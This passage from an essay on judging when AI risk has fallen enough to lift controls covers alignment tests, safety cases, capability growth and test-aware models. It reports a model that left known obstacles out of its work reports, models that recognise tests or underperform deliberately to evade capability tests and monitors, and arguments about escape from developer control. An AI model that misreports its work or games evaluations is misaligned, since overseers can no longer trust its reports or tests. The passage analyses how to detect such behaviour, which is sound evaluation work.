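OpenAI's next steps affect how informative the tests will be. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions and train it with rewards for correct behavior. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If a company trains a model on situations like those in its tests, the model may learn the right behavior or only how to pass the tests. Testers can better tell which it learned if they keep some tests out of training entirely.

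Anthropic's risk rating, for example, has not changed. The Opus 5.5 report says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as the company had concluded in an August report, before it released the model. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that the risk is still low with Mythos 5.2. The rating may well be right, but a rating carried over from an earlier report is weaker evidence than a test the new model could have failed. People who rely on the rating should ask which results would have raised it to "moderate."

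### Safety cases

Someone has to combine all this evidence into a single argument. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI wants its AI auditors to supply evidence for safety cases.

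A safety case for ending training permits might start with the claim that a model below a certain level of capability would escape its developer's control at most once in a thousand years. Three arguments could support this claim. The first is that capability tests show that these models cannot escape. The second is that, if the tests are wrong, monitors that do not depend on the mandate would catch a model trying to escape. The third is that, if the monitors fail too, the operators could shut the model down before it did serious harm, as they have shown in drills.

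The strength of this argument depends on whether it needs all three reasons or only one. If each reason has a 90% chance of holding and any one is enough, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If the argument needs all three, the chance that it holds is only 0.9³, or about 73%. The 1 in 1,000 figure also assumes that the reasons fail independently. A model that deliberately underperforms in capability tests may also hide from monitors, so two of the three reasons could fail together.

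Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have lost much of what makes a safety case useful. Engineers use safety cases from a system's design until its retirement, and change the design when they find a hazard. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished model by saying that its developer could not find a problem with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

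This criticism applies even more strongly to a case for ending a mandate. Anyone making that case should be able to explain why the danger has gone, as well as report that they found nothing. WHO's searches were convincing partly because scientists understood how smallpox survived. For AI, the equivalent might be that researchers understand how training produces deceptive behavior and can prevent it. MIRI's condition for ending a halt is that the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and this seems to require something similar.

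Other critics worry that safety cases encourage bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His concern is reasonable, since people who want permission to do something are likely to collect arguments for it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety," a document written to justify a decision already made. One suggestion is to have opponents write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities have considered and rejected risk cases. In a dispute over ending a mandate, though, both sides would argue anyway, and it would be useful to have their arguments in writing with the evidence attached.

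The bigger difficulty is that a safety case normally covers one system, run by one organization. Ending a mandate would free every developer, including those who would never write a safety case. A government could instead replace a general ban with a rule that each developer needs an approved safety case before training or releasing a powerful model. That would be much less restrictive, but an office would still have the power to refuse approval.

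### If capability keeps growing

By the time officials act on a certificate, developers may have built something more capable than anything it covers. In its September 22, 2026 report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

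These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic's threshold concerns only AI's contribution and METR's estimate includes unreleased models. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as reading METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, so an official assessment was in serious doubt within six weeks.

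Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. The company said the data could help competitors. That may be true, but METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. To certify that AI risk has fallen, a government would need examiners with a legal right to the evidence, even if the public could not see all of it.

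A certificate can allow for growth by having an expiry date and a limit on capability. It would need to expire quickly. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the earlier rate of progress lasts just over six months at 1.9 times that rate, and a little over four months at 2.8 times.

A certificate that covers systems only up to a certain capability limit can justify ending the controls on those systems, but not the power to enforce the limit, because someone still has to make sure that developers stay below it. The whole mandate could end only if the evidence covered any system that developers might build while nobody was checking. Existing tests of particular models cannot provide that evidence.

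### If the threat adapts

A test of AI risk that works this year could be nearly worthless next year, even if the test is unchanged. AI models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, and developers may train them, deliberately or not, to do well on tests. WHO's searches for smallpox did not have this problem, because the virus did not adapt to evade them.

Testers can adapt too, by keeping tests secret, replacing them often and comparing the results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also examine what happens inside a model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found internal signals of test awareness and changed models' safety-related behavior by strengthening or removing those signals. If a model still behaves well when researchers suppress such a signal, its good behavior is less likely to depend on recognizing the test. The method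 could miss a form of awareness that researchers have not learned to recognize, but it is valuable because it would probably fail for different reasons from an ordinary test.

The possibility that a model has adapted to a test does not justify dismissing every good result. A critic who takes a bad result as proof of danger, and a good result as proof only that the model recognized the test, is reasoning like Earl Warren, who in 1942 treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that it was coming. Before the test, the critic should name a result that would change their mind, such as equally good behavior when the model's internal signal that it is being tested is switched off.

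### If the harm cannot be reversed

If an AI able to cause human extinction were wrongly certified as safe, nobody could correct the mistake. People relying on the certificate would therefore need the probability of danger to be far below the 3.7% that remained after five different tests.

In the earlier break-even example, making the disaster a thousand times as harmful lowered the threshold from 10% to 0.01%. If each kind of test has a 20% chance of a blind spot, as above, testers would need five clean results from each of six kinds of test with independent blind spots to meet the lower threshold. With only five kinds, no amount of repetition would be enough. Testers probably don't have six independent kinds today, because capability tests, behavior tests, replayed conversations and AI audits could all fail if a model recognizes that it is being examined.

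Clean test results therefore could not now justify ending a mandate over systems that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for systems that could do only limited harm. If a model can at worst damage a company's records, and the company has backups, officials can accept a fairly high chance of being wrong. Tests could support lifting controls on such models today, provided there is strong evidence that they cannot do greater harm.
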